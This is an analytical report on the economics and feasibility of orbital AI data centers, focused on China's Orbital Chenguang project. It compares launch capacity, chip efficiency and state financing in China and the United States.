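This is probably because when a satellite fails, its healthy chips are lost too. Forethought, by contrast, assumes equal spending on chips in orbit and on the ground. With lighter satellites and launch prices two-thirds lower, BCG's orbital data center would cost 1.8 times as much as one on the ground if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10% do.

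A 30% failure rate seems high, since only a few percent of Starlink satellites have failed in orbit, but more can go wrong with a computing satellite. BCG's middle scenario also looks cautious about launch prices. It assumes a two-thirds cut, to about $500 per kilogram, although BCG expects about $100 eventually. In BCG's most favorable case, where Starship works as planned and 5% of satellites fail, the ratio falls to 1.1.

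Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity in orbit would cost $170 billion, more than three times the cost on the ground, according to Telecomlive's *AI’s power hunger sparks race for space data centres*. That is close to BCG's view of current costs.

Johnston told McKinsey that computing in orbit becomes competitive when launch costs about $500 per kilogram, a much easier target than Forethought's. If Starcloud meets its goal of 15 kilograms per kilowatt, launch at that price would cost $7.50 per watt, and Johnston expects the satellite's infrastructure to cost less than $5 per watt. The total would be less than $12.50, compared with the $12 to $15 he gives for infrastructure on the ground. But $5 per watt is less than a quarter of the estimate for today's Starlink satellites, and Starcloud is selling the idea to investors.

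### How cheap would the satellites have to be?

Forethought estimates that data centers on the ground cost about $11 to $17 per watt over five years, excluding chips. If an operator in orbit needs 25% more satellites to make up for failures, it can spend about $9 to $13.50 per watt of satellite, including launch, and still match that cost. Launching a satellite as light as AI1 at $200 per kilogram would cost $3 per watt, leaving about $6 to $10.50 per watt to build it. Today's Starlinks cost an estimated $22 per watt to build, so that cost would have to fall by half to nearly three-quarters.

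Halving the launch price again, to $100, would save only another $1.40 per watt, so further savings would have to come from cheaper manufacturing.

Turyshev reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. To compete with ground infrastructure that costs $10 to $40 per watt, a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. McCalip's figures for the Starlink V2 mini imply more than $800 per kilogram for building alone. At AI1's lower weight per kilowatt, the limit rises to about $700 to $2,800 per kilogram.

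This test leaves out one large saving and one large expense of computing in orbit. The data center in orbit has no electricity bill, which could save $3 to $15 per watt over five years at the prices in Google's comparison. But its satellites need replacing after about five years, while much of the infrastructure on the ground lasts for decades.

Links to the ground add to the cost. Turyshev calculates that every extra dollar per watt spent on links or operations lowers the allowance by $25 per kilogram. This cost affects on-board processing least. For work sent from the ground, Turyshev favors jobs that need a lot of computing for each bit they send or receive, such as large simulations.

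Orbital computing would have a harder time matching the cost of data centers on the ground in China than in the United States, because they are cheaper to build in China. Construction there costs about $5.5 to $6.5 million per megawatt, excluding chips, compared with $8 to $12 million in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. To match $6 per watt, Turyshev's typical satellite could cost no more than $150 per kilogram to build and launch. The Beijing project's second phase is supposed to bring costs close to those of data centers on the ground by 2030.

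### How much of a gigawatt would $8.4 billion buy?

Orbital Chenguang's credit lines would pay for between a seventh and a quarter of a one-gigawatt data center on the ground. In the most recent estimate, Young Liu, chairman of the AI server maker Foxconn, put the cost of a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A data center of that size would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks alone.

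The other figures for data centers on the ground come from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), which compares an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein with one by Nvidia.

| Estimate | Cost of 1 GW | Capacity that $8.4 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, ground, 2025 | $35 billion | 240 megawatts |
| Foxconn, ground, 2026 | Up to $47 billion | About 180 megawatts |
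| Nvidia, ground, 2025 | $50–60 billion | 140–170 megawatts |
| Wood Mackenzie, orbit | $170 billion | About 50 megawatts |
| Forethought, orbit, with launches at $100/kg | $35 billion | 240 megawatts |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center in the United States costs its owner $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including the chips. At that rate, the whole $8.4 billion would cover the cost of one for about a year.

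At Wood Mackenzie's price for computing in orbit, the credit lines would cover about a twentieth of the Beijing project's minimum goal of one gigawatt for 2035. Even 20 times as much money would be enough only if the company spent it late, because satellites launched before 2030 would probably have worn out by 2035.

Lower launch prices would help a great deal, but chips would still be the largest cost. In Forethought's median scenario, $8.4 billion would pay to build and launch almost 900 megawatts of satellites without chips. The chips would cost another $23 billion.

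## Which country has the rockets and the chips?

The United States leads in both rockets and chips. In 2025 it launched about twice as often as China and put about eight times as much payload into orbit, mostly on SpaceX rockets. China recovered its first two rocket boosters in the summer of 2026 but has not yet shown that reusing them saves money. Nvidia's chips do roughly twice as much computing per watt as the Chinese chips with published figures.

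### Launches and payload

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps the standard public record of launches, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*. The table combines it with Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026), which also uses McDowell's data. SpaceX's payload figures come from the consultancy BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* and *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). The count of China's 2026 launches comes from ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026), which describes all 70 as commercial, though the number appears to include government launches.

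| | Launches, 2025 | Payload, 2025 | Launches, 2026 to about September | Payload, 2026 to about September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 181 | 2,712 tonnes | 121 | 1,811 tonnes |
| SpaceX alone | 165 | 2,225 tonnes | More than 100 | 491 tonnes in the second quarter |
| China | 92 | 338 tonnes | 70 | 215 tonnes |

The sources estimate some weights differently, and McDowell assigns payloads to the country that owns them rather than the one that launches them. Neither problem is big enough to change the overall conclusion.

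Payload matters more than the number of launches, because many Chinese rockets are small. Lijian-1, which launched Chenguang-1, carried just over 16 tonnes in total across its first 15 flights, according to Science and Technology Daily's *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功* (2026). The average Falcon 9 flight in 2025 carried about 13.5 tonnes.

China also spreads its launches over many rocket models. It flew 25 types in 2025, while the United States flew eight. *Kinetica-1 successfully launches 9 satellites as China completes 6 orbital launches* (Deng, 2026) reports that China made six launches in six days in September 2026, using six different rockets. This variety protects China if one model is grounded, but manufacturers learn more from building the same rocket many times.

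The American lead comes largely from SpaceX. All other American companies together made 28 launches in 2025, less than a third of China's total, according to BryceTech, whose count includes Rocket Lab's flights from New Zealand. American export rules effectively prevent Chinese companies from launching satellites on American rockets, including SpaceX's.

Launches are scarce everywhere. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, says demand far exceeds supply and calls many satellite operators' launch plans unrealistic.

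SpaceX has started to move work from Falcon 9 to Starship. In November 2026 it launched no Starlink satellites on Falcon 9, the first such month in four years, according to Wall (2026), in *A vision of the future*.

### Starship's fifteenth flight

Falcon 9 lands its booster, or first stage, but discards its upper stage. SpaceX designed Starship to recover both, which is why the company's orbital computing plan depends so heavily on it, as 胡 (2026) notes in *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*.

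Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. Their combined weight was about 52 tonnes, according to STAR Market Daily's *全球民商火箭位次出炉* (2026).

The next flight lifted off from Texas on 13 November with another 26 satellites. After about 22 and a half hours, the upper stage returned to the launch site, where two mechanical arms on the tower caught it for the first time (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026)).

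SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too. After the stages separate, the booster fires its engines to turn back toward the launch site. This burn ended early because the booster was low on fuel, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026), and the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

The upper stage was harder to recover than the booster because it comes back at orbital speed and needs a heat shield. SpaceX had already caught three boosters in 2024 and 2025 and flown two of them again. It still has to recover both stages from one flight and reuse an upper stage without long repairs. If the heat shield needs weeks of work after each flight, SpaceX will need many more rockets to launch as often, and launches will cost more.

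### China recovers two boosters

China first recovered a booster on 10 July 2026, on the first flight of Long March-10B, a rocket built by the state contractor CASC. The booster had hooks instead of landing legs, and a net on a ship caught it. On 19 August the private company LandSpace landed the booster of its Zhuque-3 on legs in the Gobi Desert, about 390 kilometers from the launch site, according to ChinaTechNews' *China becomes first to recover orbital rockets using two methods* (2026). The first Zhuque-3 had reached orbit in December 2025, but its booster failed to land.

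LandSpace said after the August flight that it was moving from testing recovery to testing reuse. To reuse a rocket, engineers have to inspect its engines, tanks and landing legs and work out how many more flights those parts can make, according to a Shanghai Securities News report cited in Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). The savings depend on how much the repairs cost and how long they take.

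Those savings could be large, because a booster accounts for about 70% of a rocket's cost and the propellant for only 1% to 3%. If a booster flew ten times and needed no repairs, each launch would cost about 37% as much as a launch with a new booster. The actual savings would be smaller, because repairs cost money and the propellant kept for landing reduces the payload.

SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015 and had made more than 600 recoveries by early 2026, according to the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026). China is therefore more than ten years behind on the first landing. It may close the rest of the gap faster, since it has several rockets in development at once and can see which methods worked for SpaceX.

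The Long March-12 family is part of that effort. The basic version, which has a single-use booster, first flew in 2024 and can carry about 12 tonnes to low orbit. In June 2026 it launched the 22nd batch of satellites for a Chinese internet constellation (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Second-Quarter Space Surge Accelerates Air-Space Integration and Densifies Low-Earth Orbit* (2026)). Long March-12A, a reusable version that burns methane, reached orbit on its first flight in December 2025 but lost its booster. CASC has also designed a third version, Long March-12B, to be reusable.

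Two private Chinese rockets failed on their first flights in 2026. Space Pioneer's Tianlong-3 was the more serious failure because it is close to Falcon 9 in size and the company built it to launch large constellations. Galactic Energy's Ceres-2 is a small solid-fuel rocket that couldn't carry much data center hardware. McDowell counts four Chinese launch failures in 2026 up to about September, while all 121 American launches reached orbit.

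### Guowang and Qianfan need the same rockets

China's computing satellites have to compete for launches with two internet constellations. Guowang, owned by the state company China SatNet, is planned to have about 13,000 satellites, and Shanghai's Qianfan more than 15,000, according to China.com's *中国商业航天拐点已至吗* (2026). China put 371 satellites and other payloads into orbit in 2025. At that rate, launching the two constellations alone would take about 75 years.

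In 澎湃新闻's *2026年是中国商业航天工业化爆发期元年* (2026), Shang Lin, a manager at Qianfan's operator, said launch capacity was the main weakness of China's commercial space industry. China made 44 launches in the first half of 2026, a quarter more than a year earlier, but this pace is far too slow for plans of that size.

Guowang probably has priority for rockets. It provides communications that the government considers strategic, and CASC is still launching its satellites in small groups. A Long March-8A carried the 30th group on 20 November, according to EveryLaunch's *Long March 8A · SatNet LEO Group 30*. SpaceX also has to divide its rockets between Starlink and Starmind, but it owns all three and can set the priorities itself.

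### How many launches would one gigawatt take?

The answer depends on the weight of the satellites and the payload of the rocket:

launches = kilograms per kilowatt × 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ kilograms per launch

Long March-5B carries the most of any Chinese rocket now flying, about 25 tonnes to low orbit. The table uses two figures for Starship: the 52 tonnes it carried in September and SpaceX's target of 100 tonnes. The weights per kilowatt are for peak power.

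| Satellite design | Kilograms per kW | Weight of 1 GW | Long March-5B | Starship at 52 tonnes | Starship at 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI1 | 14 | 14,000 tonnes | 560 launches | 270 | 140 |
| Turyshev's typical design | 40 | 40,000 tonnes | 1,600 launches | 770 | 400 |
| Chenguang-1 | 67 | 67,000 tonnes | 2,680 launches | 1,290 | 670 |

Even with satellites as light as AI1, putting a gigawatt in orbit would take 560 Long March-5B launches, about six times as many as China made with all its rockets in 2025. The Long March-5B flies only a few times a year and is not reusable. The reusable Long March-10B carries about 16 tonnes, so it would need 875 launches.

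These figures are too low for a dawn-dusk orbit. A rocket bound for that orbit flies over the poles, so it doesn't get the push that the Earth's rotation gives an eastward launch, and it also has to climb higher. Long March-5, which is closely related to the 5B, can take about 15 tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit at 700 kilometers. At that payload, putting up a gigawatt of satellites like AI1 would take more than 930 launches. Starship's payload would also fall, but SpaceX has not published by how much.

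Launches would continue after the data center was complete, to replace old satellites. If the satellites last five years, keeping one gigawatt in orbit would take about 112 Long March-5B launches a year, or 28 Starship launches carrying 100 tonnes each.

SpaceX's plan would strain even Starship. The 100,000 satellites that its license requires by November 2035 would weigh about 210,000 tonnes if each weighed as much as AI1. Launching them would take 2,100 flights carrying 100 tonnes each, or one every 33 hours for eight years.

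The result means that the Beijing project cannot reach a gigawatt by 2035 with today's Chinese rockets. China is developing a much bigger one, Long March-9, which should carry more than 100 tonnes, but it is not due to fly until the early 2030s. That would leave only a few years to test it, make it reusable and launch the data center.

### What can China buy from Nvidia?

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its limits on AI chip exports to China. It had been refusing nearly all applications to export chips in the H200's class, but began to consider them case by case. The H200 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with more and faster memory.

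The rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. This stops a maker from getting under the limit by quoting the speed for a different number format. The score has to be below 21,000. An H200 scores about 15,800, while Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and remained off limits. The rule also caps memory speed, and sales of each chip to China can't exceed half the number sold in the United States.

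Beijing has restricted purchases too. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had been turning H200s away, and later that the government had approved some orders. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and in 2025 it told state-funded data centers to use only those.

Chinese buyers would probably find it harder to get approval for chips in a satellite than for chips in a data center on the ground. They have to show that the chips will not serve military purposes, which is difficult for a satellite that can analyze images of the Earth. The United States also generally refuses to export spacecraft parts to China, which would rule out Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy even if its chips were slower.

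A Chinese company could in theory put H200 chips in orbit, and one satellite needs only a few. But a project with as much state backing as Orbital Chenguang's would have good reason to use Chinese chips, because it could not count on getting American ones for thousands of satellites.

### Chinese chips in orbit

At least one Chinese GPU is already in orbit. The rocket that launched Chenguang-1 also carried Jitianxing A-04, a satellite that Zhejiang Lab developed with several partners for the Three-Body constellation. According to 宋, its computer uses a GPU from the Shanghai company MetaX. The satellite can plan its own tasks and process data on board.

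The public reports on Chenguang-1 do not name its chip. The 4-bit (INT4) rating of its eight cards converts to roughly 780 teraflops (trillion operations per second) per card in a 16-bit format. Outside estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C give the same speed, but this is only weak evidence that Chenguang-1 carries that chip, because other cards could have a similar rating and chip makers sometimes double their figures by assuming that a model can skip half its calculations.

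Zhongke Tiansuan wants 10,000 Chinese GPUs in orbit by 2030 and planned to test its Aurora 5000 computer in space in 2026. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's site says the company hopes to rival the H100, but gives no speed or power figures.

The table compares chips and complete systems at their rated speed in 16-bit formats. The figures for complete systems are 2025 estimates by SemiAnalysis. They include processors and network equipment, so they are lower per watt than the figures for chips alone.

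| Hardware | Speed (teraflops) | Power | Teraflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip | 989 | 700 watts | 1.4 |
| MetaX C500 chip | About 280 | 350 watts | 0.8 |
| Nvidia GB200 system, 72 GPUs | 180,000 | 145 kilowatts | 1.2 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix system, 384 Ascend 910C chips | 300,000 | 559 kilowatts | 0.5 |

MetaX's C500 does a little over half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Zhejiang Lab's satellite may carry a different MetaX model. Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's because it has more than five times as many chips, but it uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing. The Vera Rubin chips planned for AI1 are more efficient than the older Nvidia products in both comparisons.

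Export controls explain part of the gap. They stop China from buying the machines that make the smallest transistors, and smaller transistors generally need less energy for each operation. Huawei's published plans would not close the gap soon, since its 2026 chips would reach one petaflop in an 8-bit format, about half the speed of an H200.

### Why speed per watt counts for more in orbit

On the ground, an inefficient chip mainly means higher electricity and cooling costs. China can afford these because it has plenty of power and builds data centers cheaply. Huawei's system relies on this, using more chips and electricity to make up for slower hardware.

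In orbit, every extra watt needs more solar panel and more radiator, and a rocket has to lift them. Suppose a job takes one kilowatt on Nvidia's system and 2.3 kilowatts on Huawei's. On the ground in China, building data center capacity for the extra 1.3 kilowatts would cost about $8,000, plus the electricity. In orbit, it would cost about $29,000 at the estimated price of today's Starlink satellites, excluding launch. The operator would have to pay again when the satellite wore out.

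Matching one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems in orbit with Huawei's would take 2.3 gigawatts, or about 1,300 Long March-5B flights instead of 560, even if the satellites were as light as AI1. Moving AI computing to orbit would therefore remove China's advantage in electricity and make its disadvantages in chips and rockets matter more.

This matters much less for on-board processing, which may need only tens or hundreds of watts. Chinese hardware is good enough for most of what Chinese satellites do now.

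Getting enough chips for a large data center would also be a problem. At the power Huawei's system uses per chip, a one-gigawatt data center would need nearly 690,000 chips. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. As long as China is short of AI chips and has spare electricity, it can get more computing from nearly all of its chips on the ground than in orbit.

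## What does state capital give China in this race?

State capital gives Chinese companies time and pays for many attempts at once. It has done less to overcome the main obstacles to computing in orbit: a shortage of rockets, less efficient chips and a lack of paying customers. SpaceX also already has far more money than Orbital Chenguang could borrow.

### Is this state money for private industry?

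Semafor presented the April credit lines as part of a Chinese "strategy of injecting state capital into private industry" and credited the point to SpaceNews. In the SpaceNews article, Jones doesn't use that phrase and more cautiously describes such agreements as potential financing.

Semafor's summary doesn't fit the April deal well. A bank that offers a credit line has not yet injected any money. Orbital Chenguang is also only partly private, because the Astro-future Institute is its "actual controller", according to the Shanghai Securities News. That is the term in Chinese company law for whoever directs a company in practice, with or without a majority of the shares. The summary fits May better, when four Beijing funds bought shares in the company.

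Other analysts agree that the state directs much of the money. Anup Gholap of the consultancy Resonance told The Wire China in early 2026 that China had built its commercial space sector "through a state-directed capital architecture". *The Final Frontier* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, calls the sector a "state-orchestrated startup ecosystem".

Blaine Curcio's firm, Orbital Gateway Consulting, estimates that Chinese cities and provinces put 15.9 billion yuan into commercial space companies in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2022 and about 60% of all investment in them that year. The central government added 4.7 billion, and private investors supplied about a fifth. The total was roughly 26 billion yuan ($3.9 billion), less than half of what twelve banks say they may lend to Orbital Chenguang alone.

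Altynay Junusova of MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, told The Wire China that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up. Curcio expects most of the commercial companies to need a bailout or a merger. Both could be right, since China's industry could catch up even if most of its companies can't survive on their own.

### Patience with losses

Qianfan, Shanghai's internet constellation, shows how patient these investors can be. Shangyou News's *中国低轨卫星互联网，建成啥样了？* (2026) reports that Qianfan's operator, Shanghai Spacecom Satellite Technology (Spacecom), had no revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and lost 100 million yuan. Spacecom still raised nearly 7 billion yuan in August at a valuation of about 50 billion, according to TechNode's *Yuanxin Satellite reportedly raises nearly RMB7 billion at RMB50 billion valuation* (2026).

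Caixin Global (2026) considers that round a disappointment because Spacecom had hoped for up to 15 billion yuan. The company raised less than half of that, but more than the 5 billion yuan minimum reported in China Money Network's *Yuanxin Satellite Initiates New Round of Large Financing* (2026). According to the same article, outside investors could buy no more than 20% of the company, so that the state would keep control.

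Private investors can lose patience much faster. OneWeb, a British satellite internet company, went bankrupt in March 2020 with 74 satellites in orbit, after its main backer, SoftBank, refused to invest more. The British government and the Indian company Bharti bought it for $1 billion and finished the constellation.

But private backers can be patient too. Jeff Bezos has been patient with Blue Origin, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about nine years on Loon, a project to provide internet access from balloons, before closing it in 2021. State-owned companies can also be cautious. Lucie Sénéchal-Perrouault, a researcher in Paris, told The Wire China that these companies prefer established technology because they are "not supposed to squander public money".

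Patient capital also helps less when satellites wear out quickly. Carlos Placido, an industry consultant, points out that satellites waste part of their lives if they wait in orbit for the rest of a network. Qianfan's first satellites launched in August 2024. If they last five years, as Starlink's do, almost half their life is already gone. Computing satellites would face the same problem.

### How much do cheap loans help?

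State banks can lend at low rates, but this helps satellites less than it helps power plants or buildings. The yearly payment on a loan with equal installments is:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Suppose a Chinese company borrows at 3% and a foreign rival at 8%, and each repays its loan over the life of the equipment.

| Equipment | Yearly payment per $100 borrowed at 3% | At 8% | Saving from the cheaper loan |
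|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite that lasts 5 years | $21.80 | $25.00 | 13% |
| Building or power plant that lasts 20 years | $6.70 | $10.20 | 34% |

Most of each loan payment on a satellite goes toward the satellite's price rather than interest, because the company has to repay the loan so quickly. The 13% saving from cheap credit is useful, but BCG estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground. Cheap credit would also make Chinese data centers on the ground cheaper, and by a larger percentage for the parts that last longest.

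Orbital Chenguang doesn't need much debt yet. The first phase is meant to reach 200 kilowatts and 1,000 POPS, according to the Shanghai Securities News. About 40 satellites like Chenguang-1 would be enough if that target uses the INT4 format, as the satellite's rating does, or about 160 if it means 16-bit petaflops. ADA Space charges 33 million yuan for an average satellite, so 40 at that price would cost 1.3 billion yuan. Launching them would cost about 640 million more at 40,000 yuan per kilogram, which Xu Guoguang, chief designer of the Gravity-1 rocket, told Yicai is the typical Chinese price. The total for 40 satellites is less than 4% of the credit lines.

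Caixin's *商业航天概念持续爆火 银行如何掘金？* (2026) notes that large banks treat commercial space as a priority because it fits the government's call for more lending to technology companies. But banks have reason to hesitate, because the industry's projects cost a lot and take years to pay off, which makes them a poor fit for traditional bank lending. Caixin asks whether banks dare to lend to such young companies at all.

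### Coordinating suppliers

A government can bring together companies that would otherwise struggle to find each other. The Beijing project has a consortium, and officials want the city's new innovation center to "connect the entire industrial chain of space computing", according to Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026).

Space String (太空之弦), a planned constellation, received two 5-billion-yuan credit agreements in September, and its developers signed agreements with two rocket makers at the same event. Xia Dongkun, an executive at one of the rocket makers, Galactic Energy, told Yicai that when a rocket carries satellites from many customers, their different shapes waste space. If one constellation books the whole rocket, engineers can design the satellites and the rocket to fit each other.

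SpaceX gets the same benefit without a consortium because it builds both its rockets and its satellites. Tom's Hardware compared the two approaches in June and was unsure which would work better. SpaceX's approach has the better record in space so far, and the company can also put many more people on one problem. More than 3,500 people work on Starship in South Texas, while the satellite maker GalaxySpace has about 700 employees and the rocket company i-Space about 200, according to The Space Review's *State-owned enterprises and commercial space in China*.

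### A guaranteed first customer

Having the state as a customer has helped China's private rocket companies. Curcio calls the internet constellations "the first big, almost guaranteed source of demand" for them. When Qianfan could not get enough state rockets, it awarded LandSpace, Space Pioneer and CAS Space contracts totaling $187 million, CircleID reports. The contracts gave the companies a reason to build larger rockets, and LandSpace landed a booster in August 2026.

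Orbital Chenguang's credit lines could pay for satellites, but the company has no known customer for the computing they would provide. A purchase contract would be worth more to it than another credit line, because the contract would bring in income and give a bank something to lend against. Beijing's city government could sign one, perhaps for monitoring floods or traffic from orbit.

The United States has supported space companies effectively by buying from them. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station. SpaceX got a customer for Falcon 9, and NASA paid as SpaceX met milestones and made deliveries.

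### Does state money attract other investors?

More investors joined in the May and June share sales, after the April credit announcement, but the timing doesn't show how much the credit lines mattered. The industry was popular, conditions for share sales were good, and ADA Space raised 3.55 billion yuan in April without a comparable credit announcement.

Across the sector, central government policy seems to attract mainly other public money. Han Yuexia, a space expert at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told The Wire China that local governments felt obliged to act after the national government's 2024 work report mentioned commercial space. Jones, the SpaceNews reporter, also sees investors following central policy. This helps companies that need cash, but a city that invests because the central government has named a priority has not necessarily judged whether the technology will be profitable.

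### Solar panels, the best precedent

Chinese space companies seem to want to copy the country's success in solar panels and electric cars, according to Caixin Global's *How Is China's Commercial Space Program Progressing?* (2025). Solar is the closer comparison because it also began with huge credit lines.

In 2010 China Development Bank, a state bank that finances government priorities, agreed to provide the panel maker LDK Solar with up to 60 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) in credit over five years, slightly more than Orbital Chenguang's $8.4 billion. Suntech, then one of the world's largest panel makers, got a line of 50 billion yuan. By late 2011, solar companies had used only a small part of the bank's credit. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013, and LDK followed in 2014.

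Even so, Chinese companies now make more than 80% of the world's solar panels and their main components, and panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. The state helped with cheap land, loans and tax breaks, while competition among hundreds of companies pushed prices down.

But Chinese solar companies also had customers. In the early years they exported nearly all their panels, mostly to Europe, where Germany, Spain and Italy paid generous fixed prices for solar power. A buyer could install one panel or a million, so factories could grow gradually and learn from each batch.

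Computing in orbit has no such market yet. Song Bingchen, a co-founder of one of Space String's developers, told Yicai that the company would start with developed countries because their data centers on the ground are under more pressure. Those countries are a sensible place to look for demand, but American and European companies may not want to send data to Chinese satellites financed by state banks.

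China's success in solar may even weaken the case for computing in orbit. China can make about twice as many panels as the world installs, and manufacturers have lost billions of dollars. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, a research center in Singapore, writes that Beijing wants data centers to use clean energy that would otherwise be exported (Ma (2026)). Ma expects "green data centers" on the ground to become a focus of investment. Cheap Chinese panels would supply these centers, which don't have to be launched into space.

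### A chip plant that never made a chip

State support for chips has a more mixed record. The national chip fund has raised about 690 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014. China now makes competitive memory chips and many older types of processor, but its processors still can't match the efficiency of Nvidia's, which matters a great deal in orbit.

The worst local failure was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing. It began in 2017, with support from a district of Wuhan, and planned to invest 128 billion yuan in a plant for advanced chips. It had spent or received about 15 billion by the end of 2019. In early 2020 it pledged an unused machine for printing circuits, one of its most valuable possessions, to a local bank for a 582 million yuan loan. The district took over the company that November, and the plant closed in 2021 without having made a chip for sale.

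The Wuhan district had relied on promises from a private partner with no track record in chips. Orbital Chenguang is in a better position because it has launched a working satellite and its plan comes from engineers with experience in space. But the Wuhan case shows how a local government can keep supporting a project because it has already announced it.

A large promise of finance does not prevent a collapse, either. In 2017, China Development Bank and the national chip fund offered the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup up to 150 billion yuan. Three years later, Unigroup defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond. The state then organized a rescue, and the group's memory chip business survived.

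Governments outside China make such mistakes too. The US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost most of the money. The loss became a political scandal, which probably made American officials more cautious about later loans. Chinese officials face audits and corruption investigations, but less public pressure to end a project early.

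### Guowang and Qianfan

China's two big internet constellations are the closest precedent for Orbital Chenguang. They also need many satellites and have state backing, and they have been launching for about two years.

| | Guowang | Qianfan |
|---|---|---|
| Main backer | Central government | Shanghai city government |
| Satellites in the full plan | 12,992 | More than 15,000 |
| Launched by the end of 2025 | 136 | 108 |
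| Target for 2026 | 310 launches of satellites | 324 satellites |
| Launched in 2026 | 113 by 29 November | At least 166 by 3 November |
| Total | 249 launched | 274 in orbit |

Together, Guowang and Qianfan have about 2% of their planned satellites. The Guowang numbers come from Jonathan's Space Pages' *Xingwang Statistics* (2026) and exclude 39 test satellites. Qianfan's latest total comes from Shangyou News.

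Qianfan originally aimed to launch 648 satellites by the end of 2025 but launched a sixth of that number. China in Space's *Qianfan Wants 100+ New Satellites Launched by End of July* reports a new target of 324 launches of satellites in 2026 and another 324 in 2027. Shangyou News instead gives 324 as the total that should be in orbit at the end of 2026, which is an easier target. With eight weeks left in the year, Qianfan needed 50 more satellites to reach that total and could still come close.

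Guowang is also behind schedule. According to China in Space's *China's Mega-Constellations Mega-Article*, the plan as of December 2025 was to launch 310 satellites in 2026, 900 in 2027 and 3,600 in each of the next three years. That would have put about 8,500 in orbit by the end of 2029. Shangyou News now gives the goal for that date as about 1,300, or 10% of the constellation. This looks like the legal minimum, since China filed for Guowang with the ITU in 2020 and the ITU requires 10% after nine years. The larger targets may remain an internal ambition.

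#### Was money the problem?

Money was not the main reason for Qianfan's delays. The 6.7 billion yuan Spacecom raised in February 2024 would cover all 648 first-phase satellites at today's price of about 10 million yuan each. Launching each satellite would cost another 12 million yuan, assuming it weighs about 300 kilograms and launch costs 40,000 yuan per kilogram. Building and launching all 648 would therefore cost about 14 billion yuan, and the company's two large funding rounds raised almost that much.

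State capital could not buy China enough launches. Satellite Markets' *Update on the China Satcom Market* reports that Spacecom issued several tenders for rockets in 2025 and canceled them because too few companies bid. A Chinese rocket engineer quoted in The Star's *Trouble in orbit?* (2025) expected the shortage to last at least another decade. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, after two booster recoveries and a faster launch rate in 2026.

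Qianfan had launched 239 satellites by August 2026, and 22 of them had broken down and were sinking toward the atmosphere, according to Jonathan's Space Pages (2026). Sixteen of the 22 came from a single batch of 18.

Satellite Markets says the company struggled to raise money throughout 2025, when it had missed its targets and had few launches to show investors. By March 2026, national funds and state banks were showing interest, according to Caixin Global's *China's SpaceSail Seeks Fresh Funding to Build Rival to Starlink* (2026; SpaceSail is another name for the company). State backing did not guarantee money when the company wanted it, but it probably helped the company survive a bad year.

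In June, Ling (2026) reported in *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone* that the Qianfan constellation was still behind official targets and that there were concerns about its speed and cost. The outlook had improved by the autumn. Satellite internet missions made up nearly a third of China's 80 launches in 2026 up to 9 November, according to CCTV's *我国加速低轨卫星互联网组网* (2026). A Chinese state project can speed up even after missing its first target by a wide margin.

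Orbital Chenguang is likely to have a harder time than Qianfan. MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics* explains that the government supports communications satellites largely for national security. People also already pay for satellite internet. Starlink had revenue of $11.39 billion in 2025, according to Shangyou News, so Qianfan's investors can at least see that the business exists.

### Too many constellations

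Several local governments are supporting similar projects because they don't want to miss a new industry. Beijing has three groups, and Xinhua reports that Chengdu wants to become a national center for space computing. Yicai reported in September that Shanghai wanted to put gigawatt-scale computing into orbit with a project called Mingzhu, or Pearl. The Shanghai Future Industry Fund had already invested in a Beijing competitor, Zhongke Tiansuan, according to Caixin.

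Xia describes China's situation as "many satellites, few rockets". Five planned constellations (ADA Space, Three-Body, Xingshu, Space String and Tiansuan) would total about 6,000 computing satellites. Launching them at China's 2025 rate would take 16 years, even if no launches went to Guowang, Qianfan or Orbital Chenguang.

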